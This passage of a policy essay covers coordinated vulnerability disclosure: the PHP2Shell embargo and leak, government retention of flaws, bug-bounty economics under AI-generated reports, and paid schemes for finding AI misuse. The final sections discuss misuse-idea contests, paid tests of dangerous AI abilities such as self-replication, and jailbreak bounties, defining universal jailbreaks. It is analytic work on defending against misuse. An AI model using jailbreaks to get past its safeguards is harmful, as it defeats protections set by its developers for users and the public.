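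The finder first describes the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software. PHP's developers had noticed the first signs of one of the two flaws in 2024, but they knew of no way to exploit it, and every repair they considered had drawbacks. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team worked by consensus, could not agree, and let the work stall and restart for months. The foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and on 24 August the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it.

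Two reports in one day are good evidence that others could find the flaw too. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks because Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, so both were examining the same code at the same time by arrangement.

Next, the maintainers have to confirm that the flaw is real. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the flaw before the team gives a verdict. This takes time when there are many reports. By the PHP Foundation's count, the team published 15 flaws between July and October and rejected over 100 reports that were wrong, repeated earlier ones or described something nobody could reproduce. Calif made confirmation easy by privately supplying a working demonstration, which would have been dangerous to publish. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the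 PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, reports that once the team saw it, everyone agreed the problem was real.

The fix took longer because the fault lay in code that nearly every request to a website passes through, and the repair changed 390 files. The developers proposed it on 25 September and finished it on 18 October. They knew they would need another release if they missed a single instance of the fault, and they needed one in November. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of that month's patches completed the PHP2Shell repair.

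During the embargo, the people who know about the flaw prepare protections for everyone else. PHP's developers publish source code, but most users get PHP from a Linux distribution or a hosting company, which has to build its own version. The team therefore gave distributors the fix early, and firewall companies prepared rules to protect sites that would be slow to install it. Close to 100 vendors took part, and all were to release their fixes at the same time as the public announcement.

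The release came on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report and within the industry's usual limit of 90.

### How long to keep quiet

Until a fix exists, a high rate of rediscovery is a reason to work faster, but usually not a reason to announce the flaw. Once the fix is ready, secrecy does further harm because people who could have installed the fix remain unprotected.

Suppose half the owners would install a fix at a steady pace over one week, whether they heard about it privately or publicly. The other half would act only after a public release, and would then take a month. The maintainers can release the fix publicly now, or spend a week giving it privately to the first half.

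Releasing now exposes the first half to every attacker for three and a half days on average. Waiting protects that half from attackers who have not found the flaw, but gives attackers who have found it an extra week to exploit the second half. If attackers start searching at the beginning of that week, the two choices are equally good when the average search takes exactly a week. Waiting cuts the exposure that the choice affects by about 70 per cent if the average search takes a month, but makes it about two and a half times as large if the average search takes a day.

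Private distribution of a fix should therefore last no longer than roughly the time attackers need to find the flaw, and less if they have already been searching for some time. The Linux kernel project's rule is to treat AI-found bugs as public, which amounts to assuming that attackers need almost no time to find them.

But the time needed to find a flaw can fall sharply during an embargo. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of open source software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) that the company found the flaw that same night by giving an AI model a basic prompt. The flaw had been in PHP for more than a decade, but finding it took one night once somebody knew which program to search and that it contained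 something serious.

### The PHP2Shell leak

By the following Tuesday, many people had the same hint. An anonymous post about the flaws appeared on a technology forum. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the poster had not known about any restrictions. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real.

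The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, to Wednesday, but could not release immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix. So for most of a day attackers knew roughly where to look, and owners had neither a fix nor reliable advice. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, found that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the practical details. The most widely repeated stopgap applied to only one of the two flaws, and none of the write-ups he read included the measure that the official advice put first for the other. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

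Early on Wednesday, Chainguard published fixed versions more than six hours before everyone else. Lorenc said it did so because the flaw had been easy to find, much about it was already public, and other vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that nobody had confirmed a working attack and that the vendors had only seen attempts. The foundation complained that any attacker could study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it.

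Lorenc's first reason is a version of the argument that attackers would find the flaw anyway, and by Tuesday night that argument was fairly good. If attackers with a hint need only a night, six hours of secrecy protects people from only some of them. But releasing early helps when owners can start installing the fix, and most PHP users don't get PHP from Chainguard, so they faced six hours of extra risk with nothing to install. Barnes, who thought Chainguard was wrong, adds that somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first sign of probing would never last.

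It is still unclear whether attackers found the flaw independently. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit it on 17 October, four days before the release. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) says the attackers may have found the flaws themselves or stolen the details. Theft is plausible because so many vendors were involved. Even if each of 100 recipients had only a 1 per cent chance of letting the details out, the chance that at least one did would be 63 per cent.

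Attack attempts became widespread soon after the release, but by 30 October there had been no wave of successful attacks. Whittaker concludes that coordinated disclosure worked, since the largest hosts had the fix in time. He also says that the flaws were hard to exploit, so the secrecy may only partly explain the outcome. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch, which would leave their owners exposed to flaws that the announcement had made public.

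### Flaws that a government keeps

Sometimes the finder doesn't want the flaw fixed. Intelligence agencies use secret flaws to spy on foreign governments and criminals, and reporting a flaw to the software's maker would eventually make it useless for spying. The United States uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017, to decide whether to report a flaw.

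When an agency learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known, it submits the flaw to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which notifies the other agencies involved. A board with members from the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security then tries to reach a consensus on whether to disclose the flaw, and votes if it can't. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the maker within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it has to reconsider every year.

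The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, whether the maker would fix the flaw, what intelligence the government would lose, and how likely others are to find the flaw. If foreign attackers would find it anyway, the usual argument here supports a private report, because keeping the flaw secret leaves Americans exposed in return for an advantage that won't last. The case for keeping it secret is stronger if nobody else is likely to find it.

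Officials have little evidence for that judgement. Published rediscovery rates mostly come from comparing public researchers with one another, and a foreign agency that knows of the same flaw won't say so. People who want to keep using a flaw also have a reason to believe that nobody else could find it.

Considering flaws one at a time can also hide the total risk. If each has a 6 per cent chance of rediscovery in a year, close to the RAND estimate, keeping any one of them secret may look reasonable. But an agency that keeps twenty has a 71 per cent chance that somebody else finds at least one within the year, if the discoveries are independent. A yearly review may now be too slow, because by summer a cheap AI model may be able to find a flaw that only a few experts could find in January.

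Even if the officials are right about rediscovery, they can still lose the secret. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Symantec, a security company, later found that a Chinese group had been using a version of another NSA tool since 2016, before the leak, and thought the group might have reconstructed it after seeing the NSA use it. An agency that uses a flaw gives its targets an opportunity to learn it, so the chance that others will get it depends partly on what the agency does.

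Outsiders can't tell how often the board gets this wrong. According to a declassified report for 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws that year, including ten it had reviewed in earlier years, but the report didn't include how many the government had kept secret.

### Potency and counterfactual rarity

Much dual-use knowledge has no maker to notify. For these cases, writers on information hazards have proposed a quick test of whether a piece of knowledge calls for caution. The first criterion is its potency, meaning how many people it could affect, how severely and for how long. The second is its counterfactual rarity, meaning how few people already have it or would soon get it anyway.

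Knowledge with little potency needs no further thought. If knowledge is potent but not rare, secrecy achieves little, and making the knowledge harder to use works better. For example, everyone knows that nuclear weapons are possible, so governments guard uranium. If knowledge is both potent and rare, the finder should think carefully before developing or sharing it. The options include publishing only a part, telling only some people, and keeping quiet while watching for signs that others are close to finding it.

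The test is useful because it stops people worrying about everything. But rarity depends on whom you count, since experts may already know what most potential attackers don't. It also matters what counts as "soon". Several teams found the PHP flaw within two weeks of one another, so it was hardly rare. It was still worth keeping quiet while the developers wrote a fix, because a secret only has to last until the repair is done.

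### Reporting what AI models can do

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar procedure for AI. A developer's employee or an independent researcher might discover that a model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit software flaws by itself or make it much easier for non-experts to produce weapons. They would report this to a coordinator, preferably in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond, to give them as much time as possible before the public heard.

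In one of their examples, a developer discovers before releasing a model that it is good at cyberattacks. The government and the developer then use that ability to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In another, an improved biological design tool gives its users more dangerous abilities, and governments follow progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

The comparison with software works better for the first example, because defenders can patch the flaws that a model finds. Anthropic's Project Glasswing later did much the same thing voluntarily. In the second example, there may be nothing to patch. A developer can restrict its own model, but another company may build a similar one within months, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The report is then useful only if someone can use the extra time it provides.

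O'Brien and colleagues also identified obstacles. Experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous enough to report, companies have reasons not to report them, and for some risks no agency is clearly responsible. A vague definition of what to report could lead to too few reports, or to too many if companies report everything to avoid liability.

Governments and companies have adopted parts of the idea. The proposal built on a reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That March, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office and send it summaries of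 their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. None of these measures creates the central coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues wanted. The agreement among developers is especially incomplete because the hospitals, utilities and laboratories that might have to defend themselves are not members.

### Tiered access in biology

In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with colleagues at other organisations, followed the software model closely. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch dangerous requests, and the researchers found that AI design tools had exposed gaps in it.

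They treated the discovery much as a security researcher would treat an unpatched flaw. Before publishing, they privately told people who could help fix it, including makers of screening software, DNA suppliers and government officials. Several of the software makers helped them improve the tools and became co-authors. The public learned about the problem only after companies had begun to use the improved software, roughly two years after the project started.

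The paper reported the overall findings but left out data and code that might help someone evade screening. Researchers can apply for these to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and biosecurity experts review the requests. The material is tiered by how dangerous it could be, and recipients sign agreements limiting how they use it. Later reviews will allow material to become public if it stops being hazardous, and an endowment set up for the scheme pays its running costs.

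This was a sensible use of the argument from rediscovery. AI design tools were spreading, so others could well have found the same problem, and the toolmakers needed to hear about it quickly. That reasoning did not support publishing the details. Relatively few companies screen DNA orders, so the researchers could reach many of the people who needed the fix without telling everyone. They could not have done this if the fix had depended on thousands of unknown laboratories.

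Improved screening also protects only against orders placed with companies that use it. If the repair is incomplete when the paper appears, that is a reason to keep withholding the details. By contrast, people who find software flaws commonly publish everything once a patch is out.

### What restriction costs

Any restricted list leaves out some people who could have helped. Large hosts and distributors heard about the PHP flaws early, while people who ran their own servers had to rely on rumours. A biologist at a small institution may have a good use for the screening data but find it harder to satisfy a reviewer than someone at a famous university would. Those left out might also have noticed a mistake. Limited access to the data on botulinum toxin H helped a false alarm last for about two years.

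Gatekeepers also make the opposite error, approving someone who is careless or dishonest. A committee is more likely to hear complaints from people it refuses than to learn that someone it approved has misused the material, so it may learn little about the more serious error. Gatekeepers may also have interests of their own. A vendor on an early-warning list can protect its customers before its competitors protect theirs, so it may not want the list to grow.

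Telling more people reduces these problems but makes a leak more likely. The best compromise is often to tell people at different times. The people writing the fix need to know first, while a distributor that can package it in two days doesn't need two months' notice. Before telling anyone new, the coordinator can ask how many users that recipient would protect and whether the recipient could wait.

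Private reporting also makes it easier for maintainers to do nothing. PHP's developers had signs of the problem for about two years before a working attack made the repair urgent, and no outsider knew about it, so none could press them to act. A private report should therefore include a publication date. The finder may agree to postpone it if the maintainers are making progress, but without a deadline the wait could last until an attacker finds the flaw.

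## What a bounty changes in software security

A bounty pays outsiders, usually called hunters, to look for flaws, because somebody honest has to find a flaw before anybody can report it privately. It normally comes with permission to test the product and a private place to send the results. It may also persuade a few people to report a flaw they would otherwise have sold to criminals.

A software project can take private reports of security flaws without paying for them. Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, lost its bounty funding in spring 2026 but still takes reports, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Paying is therefore justified only if it leads to searching that nobody would otherwise have done, or brings in reports that would otherwise have gone to someone more likely to misuse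 them.

### A race between honest finders and attackers

Suppose honest finders as a group find a particular flaw at a rate of H per year, attackers as a group find it at a rate of L, and the company fixes it as soon as an honest finder reports it. If both rates are constant, the chance that the honest finders come first is

H/(H + L)

If the attackers come first, they can use the flaw until an honest finder catches up, which takes another 1/H years on average. Counting the races they lose as a lead of zero, the attackers' expected lead in years is

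L/(H(H + L))

The table uses invented rates to show what happens when a bounty doubles H from 0.5 to 1.

| Attackers' rate | Chance that honest finders come first | Attackers' expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.5 | Rises from 50 to 67 per cent | Falls from 12 months to 4 |
| L = 0.01 | Rises from 98 to 99 per cent | Falls from about 14 days to 4 |

The bounty cuts the time attackers have to exploit the flaw by eight months in the first case and by only about ten days in the second. So the claim that attackers would find it anyway is more useful to someone funding a search than to someone publishing a result. A publisher uses the claim to show that publication does little harm, but it is the main reason to offer a bounty, because finding a flaw that no attacker would have found protects nobody.

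A search also produces findings that can leak. Suppose a leaked finding gives attackers three months of use. When L is 0.01, all honest findings come through the bounty, and only those can leak, a leak chance above about 12 per cent cancels the gain. If only the extra half of the findings come through the bounty, the limit is about 24 per cent. When L is 0.5, the bounty is worth having even if every finding leaks. This assumes that a fix exists, which is much less certain when a bounty pays people to find ways to misuse AI.

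A bounty that recruits someone who would otherwise have worked for the attackers raises H and lowers L. If H and L both start at 0.5, raising H to 0.6 with new hunters cuts the attackers' lead from 12 months to about 9. If the extra 0.1 comes from the attackers' side instead, L drops to 0.4 and the lead falls to 8 months.

This may not happen often. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) notes that exploit brokers, who buy working attacks, tend to offer far more than bounty schemes but want only a few kinds of flaw. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites research by Allodi showing that prices on underground markets match or exceed legitimate bounties. A bounty will therefore seldom outbid the illegal market, but it also offers hunters safety from prosecution and a reputation they can use openly. Atefi and colleagues acknowledge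 that a dishonest hunter could collect the reward and still use the flaw.

### What higher rewards buy

A bounty raises H only if it prompts searching that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If a hunter would have found and reported the same flaw without payment, paying them may be fair, but it doesn't shorten the time attackers have to exploit the flaw.

Some of the best evidence on how much more people search for flaws when the pay rises comes from Google. In July 2024 the company raised the top reward in its main bounty scheme from $31,337 to $101,010, after about a decade with little change. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the six months after the increase with the eighteen months before it. Reports rose by 37 per cent, from 35 flaws a month to about 48, while the average payment per flaw rose by 177 per cent. At that rate, doubling the pay brings in about 20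 per cent more flaws.

On those averages, Google's monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. Each extra flaw cost Google roughly $11,500, nearly three times the new average payment, because Google also paid the higher prices for flaws that hunters would probably have reported at the old prices.

The extra flaws were more valuable than average, however. Reported flaws in Google's most sensitive systems rose from about one every three months to more than three a month, and reports that reviewers marked as exceptional roughly tripled. The counts are small, and Wang and colleagues warn that other events could have contributed. When they excluded cloud products, which got a separate scheme during the same period, the total number of flaws no longer rose, but the number of high-value ones still did. The money therefore seems to have raised the value of the flaws reported more reliably than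 their number.

Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of hunter. Incidental hunters find flaws while using a product and need only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile. Professionals go where the work pays best. After the rise, established hunters shifted to the most valuable targets, and the share of reports about second-tier systems fell by half. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few of them were unusually productive.

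Some of those newcomers may have come from other companies' schemes. If so, part of Google's gain was a loss for other companies' users, and H rose less for software as a whole than for Google.

Hunters do move between schemes. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, studied 35 public schemes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a scheme's launch and then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, the weekly rate after a year is about a fifth of the first week's. Hunters earned more on average for later flaws, but not enough to make up for the difficulty of finding them, so they switched to newer schemes.

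Maillart and colleagues also concluded that each hunter can expect to find only a limited number of flaws in a scheme. If people notice different things, a scheme gains more from new hunters than from longer hours by existing ones. However, Zrahia and colleagues, whom Oyama and colleagues cite, found that duplicate reports increased disproportionately when the pandemic brought more people to one platform.

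A drop in bug reports doesn't by itself show that software has become more secure. Google closed a bounty for popular Android apps, begun in 2017, because hunters were submitting fewer flaws, and the company credited better security, according to CyberScoop's *Google to wind down app store bug bounty*. If the easy flaws had gone, attackers would have had a harder time too. But if the hunters had left for better-paid work, H would have fallen while L stayed the same.

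### Do hunters find the flaws that attackers use?

The race formula assumes that hunters find flaws the company's staff would miss, and that attackers are looking for the same flaws. The Chromium and Firefox study by Atefi and colleagues is one of the few to compare all three groups.

Outsiders supplied 48 per cent of the valid security reports on Chromium and 30 per cent of those on Firefox. Their reports differed from the staff's in severity, type of error and the part of the browser affected. In Chromium, 79 per cent of outsiders' reports concerned stable releases, compared with 50 per cent of the staff's. These differences suggest that the bounties brought in reports that the internal teams were not providing.

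Bounty hunters and staff can have different habits and still eventually find many of the same flaws, so a difference in habits doesn't show that the staff would have missed any particular flaw. Wang and colleagues had access to Google's own records, and they still call it a major open question whether internal work would have found the high-value flaws that hunters reported.

Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. About 71 per cent of the exploited Chromium flaws were of high severity, compared with 45 per cent of those outsiders reported. In Firefox, 63 per cent of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26 per cent of those outsiders reported. Errors in handling blocks of memory were the most commonly exploited type in both browsers, and hunters also reported many of them. But hunters rarely reported flaws in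 the part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often.

These comparisons include only the flaws attackers used, and attackers may have found others. An attacker who comes across a minor flaw, or one in a development release, has little reason to exploit it. Hunters may therefore be finding many of the same flaws as attackers, along with a much larger number that attackers would ignore. Atefi and colleagues caution that 55 cases may be too few to generalise from.

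Those 55 came from more than 31,000 valid reports, so most reports concerned flaws that nobody is known to have attacked. Those reports may still have prevented attacks, since a flaw fixed in time leaves no record of the attack it prevented. But the low number is a good reason to pay more for the kinds of flaw that attackers want, as Atefi and colleagues recommend.

### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

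The studies of rewards and overlap mostly describe people who had to work for their findings. In 2026 anyone could ask an AI model for a plausible security report and submit it unread. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled in three weeks in March, and that most of the increase was false alarms and poor AI-generated findings. The curl project ended its bounty in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April.

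The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded the Node.js rewards, also paused payments. InfoWorld reported that it had spent 80 per cent of its money on finding flaws and 20 per cent on fixing them. HackerOne, the platform behind it, said that AI had substantially shifted the balance between the flaws people found and those open source projects could fix.

An example with invented numbers shows why the reports keep coming. Suppose an AI-written report costs $1 to produce, has a 1 per cent chance of being valid, and could earn $5,000. It earns $50 on average, so people will send as many as they can. If each report takes $200 of an engineer's time to check, the company spends $20,000 on checks for each valid report it finds, four times the reward.

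Cutting the reward is a poor remedy. The careless sender still profits until the reward falls below $100, while a skilled hunter who puts $4,000 worth of work into a search with an even chance of success gives up once the reward falls below $8,000. According to Oyama and colleagues, Stenberg acknowledged before he ended curl's bounty that even lowering the reward would put off some highly skilled people.

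A deposit is more selective. If senders lose $100 whenever a report is worthless, a careless sender can expect to lose about $50 per report, while a skilled hunter risks little. The platform Cantina has introduced deposits, which it returns when it rejects a report made in good faith. Oyama and colleagues note that a deposit is a bigger obstacle for hunters who lack ordinary bank access.

Ending payment altogether does not necessarily end honest reporting. By spring, Stenberg was seeing fewer junk reports and more credible ones, according to ThreatCluster's *Increased AI-Generated Security Reports Overwhelm Open Source Maintainers*. AI models were improving over the same months, so ending the bounty may have had little to do with the change in quality. But people were evidently still willing to search curl's code without being paid.

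### GitHub's two price lists

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open source code, tried to discourage bad reports without losing good bug hunters. In May 2026 it began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw and told hunters that one well-researched finding was worth more than ten speculative ones. In July it split its bounty program in two.

| Severity | Public reward | Invited hunters' reward |
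|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's new public rewards were at least 50% lower than the old ones at every level, and a critical flaw had previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A bug hunter can join the better-paid VIP tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub (2026) told newcomers, "You earn more by submitting better", and those without a good record on HackerOne get up to four submissions to establish one.

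This fits the evidence from Google quite well. Incidental hunters don't respond much to price, so GitHub may lose few of their reports by paying less. It still pays professionals enough to keep them. The limit on submissions probably does more than the lower prices to reduce junk, because a careless sender would still submit a thousand reports at $250 each, but the limit allows only four.

Paying newcomers less risks losing skilled people who have not yet proved themselves. A few productive newcomers accounted for part of Google's improvement in 2024, and GitHub would now pay such a person a third of what it pays invited researchers for a first critical flaw. Requiring a working demonstration also puts more finished attacks in inboxes and on hunters' computers, and a leaked attack would do more damage than a leaked description.

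### Google's freeze

Google was the first to change its bounties. In spring 2026 it cut payments for Chrome flaws and raised some for Android, prioritizing the kinds of flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

The largest Android reward, for an especially difficult attack on the security chip in its phones, rose to $1.5 million.

Google's scheme for open source software had more basic problems. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that by March the scheme was receiving AI-generated reports. Some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, and others described real coding mistakes that no attacker could reach. Google demanded stronger proof and dropped some of the smaller rewards, but this was not enough. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports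 of product flaws through the scheme, which had paid between $100 and $31,337.

Google said that the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It still accepts reports about the supply chain (the systems it uses to build and distribute the software) and expects to give an update in early 2027. Meanwhile, it has directed bounty hunters to its other schemes, including one that rewards patches.

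Node.js stopped paying for reports but continued to accept them, whereas Google also stopped accepting reports of product flaws through this scheme. Refusing reports saves more work, but it turns away people who would have reported a real flaw without payment. Apple took a middle course in August by capping the number of open reports. Ticong (2026) says in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* that the cap raised concerns about delays to credible reports.

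Google can withstand the loss better than most companies. Keverenge reports that one of Google's AI agents has found more than 500 flaws in its web applications, and that others prevent hundreds more every month. But the makers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, say Google is "completely overwhelmed" by AI-found flaws reported from inside and outside the company. If they are right, removing junk reports will not be enough, because Google also has more real flaws than it can handle quickly.

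### When searching is cheap and checking is not

A report helps in the race only once somebody has confirmed it. Suppose a company's team can check ten reports a week. It used to receive eight a week, two of them real, and confirmed both. Now it receives forty, four of them real. If the team can't tell which are real without checking, and picks ten at random, it will confirm one a week on average, half as many as before, even though hunters are finding twice as many flaws. If H falls from 1 to 0.5 as a result, and L is 0.5, the attackers' expected lead goes back up from 4 months to 12.

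Even valid reports can cause trouble by lengthening the queue for fixes. Suppose AI tools let honest finders and attackers each find a flaw in a month on average, and a fix takes another 30 days. If honest finders search twice as much and the fix still takes 30 days, attackers have about two weeks less to use the flaw. But if the extra reports delay the fix by more than about 16 days, attackers have more time than before.

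Oyama and colleagues modelled the opposite danger, that rules against junk reports drive away good hunters. The rules don't deter attackers, who don't use bounty platforms. In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. If checking reports were free, this would raise the company's total costs by 9 per cent, because attackers would find more flaws before hunters did. Above a certain cost of checking, stricter rules save the company money overall. That break-even cost is higher for companies with more to lose from an attack.

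In the model, the remaining hunters each succeed more often, so a platform that watches only individual success rates could easily think the rules were working. Oyama and colleagues suggest a safer test. A rule has certainly helped if the money it saves exceeds the number of valid serious reports it loses times the cost of a successful attack. If a rule saves $500,000 and loses three such reports, it passes when an attack costs less than about $167,000. A rule that fails the test may still have helped, since attackers might never have found the flaws in the lost reports.

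The model includes no worthless reports, although they are the reason for the rules. It therefore leaves out the main benefit of a good filter, an important gap that its creators acknowledge. Attackers also win most races in the main example. If they win a smaller, more plausible share, the rules help at a lower cost of checking.

Cheap AI searches also change which findings are worth paying for. In the Echo test, a whole search with an open AI model cost about $22. A company that pays $5,000 for a flaw such a search would have found is paying for work it could have done itself. It could run the common models first, keep a dated list of what they find, and pay hunters only for confirmed flaws that are not on the list. The list would also help answer Wang and colleagues' question about what internal work would have found anyway. Hunters would have to trust the company not to add their findings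 to the list afterwards, so the bounty platform could perhaps hold a copy.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) predicts that bounty schemes will increasingly pay for evidence that is ready to review rather than for "generated suspicion". Google has already shifted its rewards towards reports its engineers can act on, reasoning that AI has made it easier to explain a flaw and propose a fix (Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). In November OpenAI raised its top reward for software flaws to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), so the flood of reports has not made rare and serious findings less valuable.

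A bounty program that pays most for flaws AI misses will pay least for the flaws ordinary attackers can find most easily. This makes sense only if the company looks for the easy flaws itself and fixes them quickly. Google can search for them, but a volunteer project may have nobody to run the models or read the results. Funding such a project to check and fix flaws would probably protect more people than another bounty for finding them.

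## Paying people to find ways to misuse AI

Software bounties usually pay for reports of flaws that an engineer can repair. Schemes that pay people to look for ways to misuse AI can reward an idea for misuse, such as a short essay on how a criminal could use a chatbot; a test that measures a dangerous ability, such as a set of automatically scored tasks; or a demonstration that a safeguard fails, in which the chatbot gives an answer that its maker meant to block.

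Whether any of these is worth paying for depends on whether attackers would have it anyway and whether the sponsor can act on it.

### Contests for ideas

On 1 April 2006, Schneier announced a contest on his blog for the best "movie-plot threat", his term for a frightening story too specific to build security policy around. The prize was a signed copy of one of his books. *The Scariest Terror Threat of All* (Schneier, 2006) reports that the post had 782 comments by the end of the month. Some people emailed him to say that their ideas were too terrifying to post. Others accused him of helping terrorists.

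Schneier replied that good terrorist ideas are "a dime a dozen" and that execution is hard, because recruits are scarce, plans are difficult to coordinate and mistakes are easy to make. If he was right, the contest did little harm. But an idea that anyone could have doesn't help defenders much either. Adweek quotes an earlier article in which he argued that defending against particular plots "only works if we guess right", and that the money would be better spent on intelligence and investigation. That is an objection to paying for such ideas in the hope of preventing attacks, though not to his contest, which made fun of movie-plot thinking.

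In 2007 a blogger on the *New York Times* website also invited readers to suggest terrorist attacks, and defended this as a public service. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "movie-plot threat contests"* quotes the blogger as presuming that far more opponents of terrorism than terrorists read the blog. That may well be true, but few of those opponents could defend anything, and a single terrorist could do a lot of harm with a good idea.

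The average idea may be easy to come up with, but a contest also picks out the best ones. Announcing a winner therefore creates an attention hazard, even if every plot was obvious to somebody.

In late 2023, OpenAI ran a more serious contest, the *Preparedness Challenge*. OpenAI asked entrants to imagine that they were malicious and had unrestricted access to its models, and to describe the most "unique, while still being probable" catastrophic misuse. It offered up to ten entrants $25,000 each in credits for using its models, promised to publish novel ideas, and hoped to recruit some of the best entrants.

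OpenAI received hundreds of entries and chose ten winners. It published the titles of nine winning entries with their authors' names, but not the entries themselves. The subjects included financial crises, blackmail and interference with medical care. The best entries included proofs of concept and showed an advantage over doing the same thing without AI. Asking for such an advantage is sensible because it excludes misuse that criminals could manage just as well by other means.

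However, the contest rewarded ideas for being unusual and for how much damage they could do. Nearly the same qualities, rarity and potency, are reasons for caution about an information hazard. So the better such a contest works, the more dangerous its winning entries are to publish. OpenAI was wise to publish only titles, even though it had promised more.

About 70 per cent of entrants wrote about persuasion, including radicalisation and political influence. An idea that occurs to so many people has almost certainly occurred to propagandists too, so publishing it would do little harm. The idea was also of limited use to OpenAI, which was already studying persuasion. The company said the contest had revealed new types of risk and would help it improve its testing, but did not describe any specific changes.

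Schneier's reply to his critics is weaker for AI than it was for terrorism in 2006, because it relies on ideas being hard to carry out. An idea is more dangerous when the reader can have an AI agent carry it out. In the 2026 tests of simulated cyberattacks, AI agents did nearly all the work for novices for less than $20.

### Buying tests

In autumn 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, offered to pay outsiders for tests of what AI agents can do by themselves. One example was a test of whether a system could copy itself across the internet. Applicants first submitted a design, and those who passed got £2,000 for computing and then built the test. The institute expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, or £100 to £200 per hour of development. It extended the first deadline by two weeks because interest was higher than expected.

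A test of whether a model can be misused is usually less useful to an attacker than an idea for how to misuse it. An attacker who wants to know whether a model will help with a crime can simply try it, but the people deciding whether to release the model and how to protect it need a carefully designed score. They can also reuse the test on later models, whereas a software flaw is worth finding only once.

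The institute can't repair a company's model, so a bad result makes people safer only if the developer or a government acts on it. Developers often train models on tasks with automatic scoring, so a good test of a dangerous ability, if leaked, could help someone train a model to have that ability. A leaked test also becomes less informative, because developers may have trained models on it.

The institute also wanted to buy or license "scaffolding", the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools. Without good scaffolding, a tester may underestimate what a model can do. The same software would make an attacker's agent more capable, but companies are already building it for ordinary work, so attackers would probably get something similar anyway.

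Others have paid for tests through prizes. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that the SafeBench competition awarded $250,000 to eight new benchmarks for measuring and reducing risks from AI.

### Paying people to break safeguards

Most of the money now goes to people who can show that a safeguard fails. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works reliably across a wide range of forbidden requests, so it is much more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single request.

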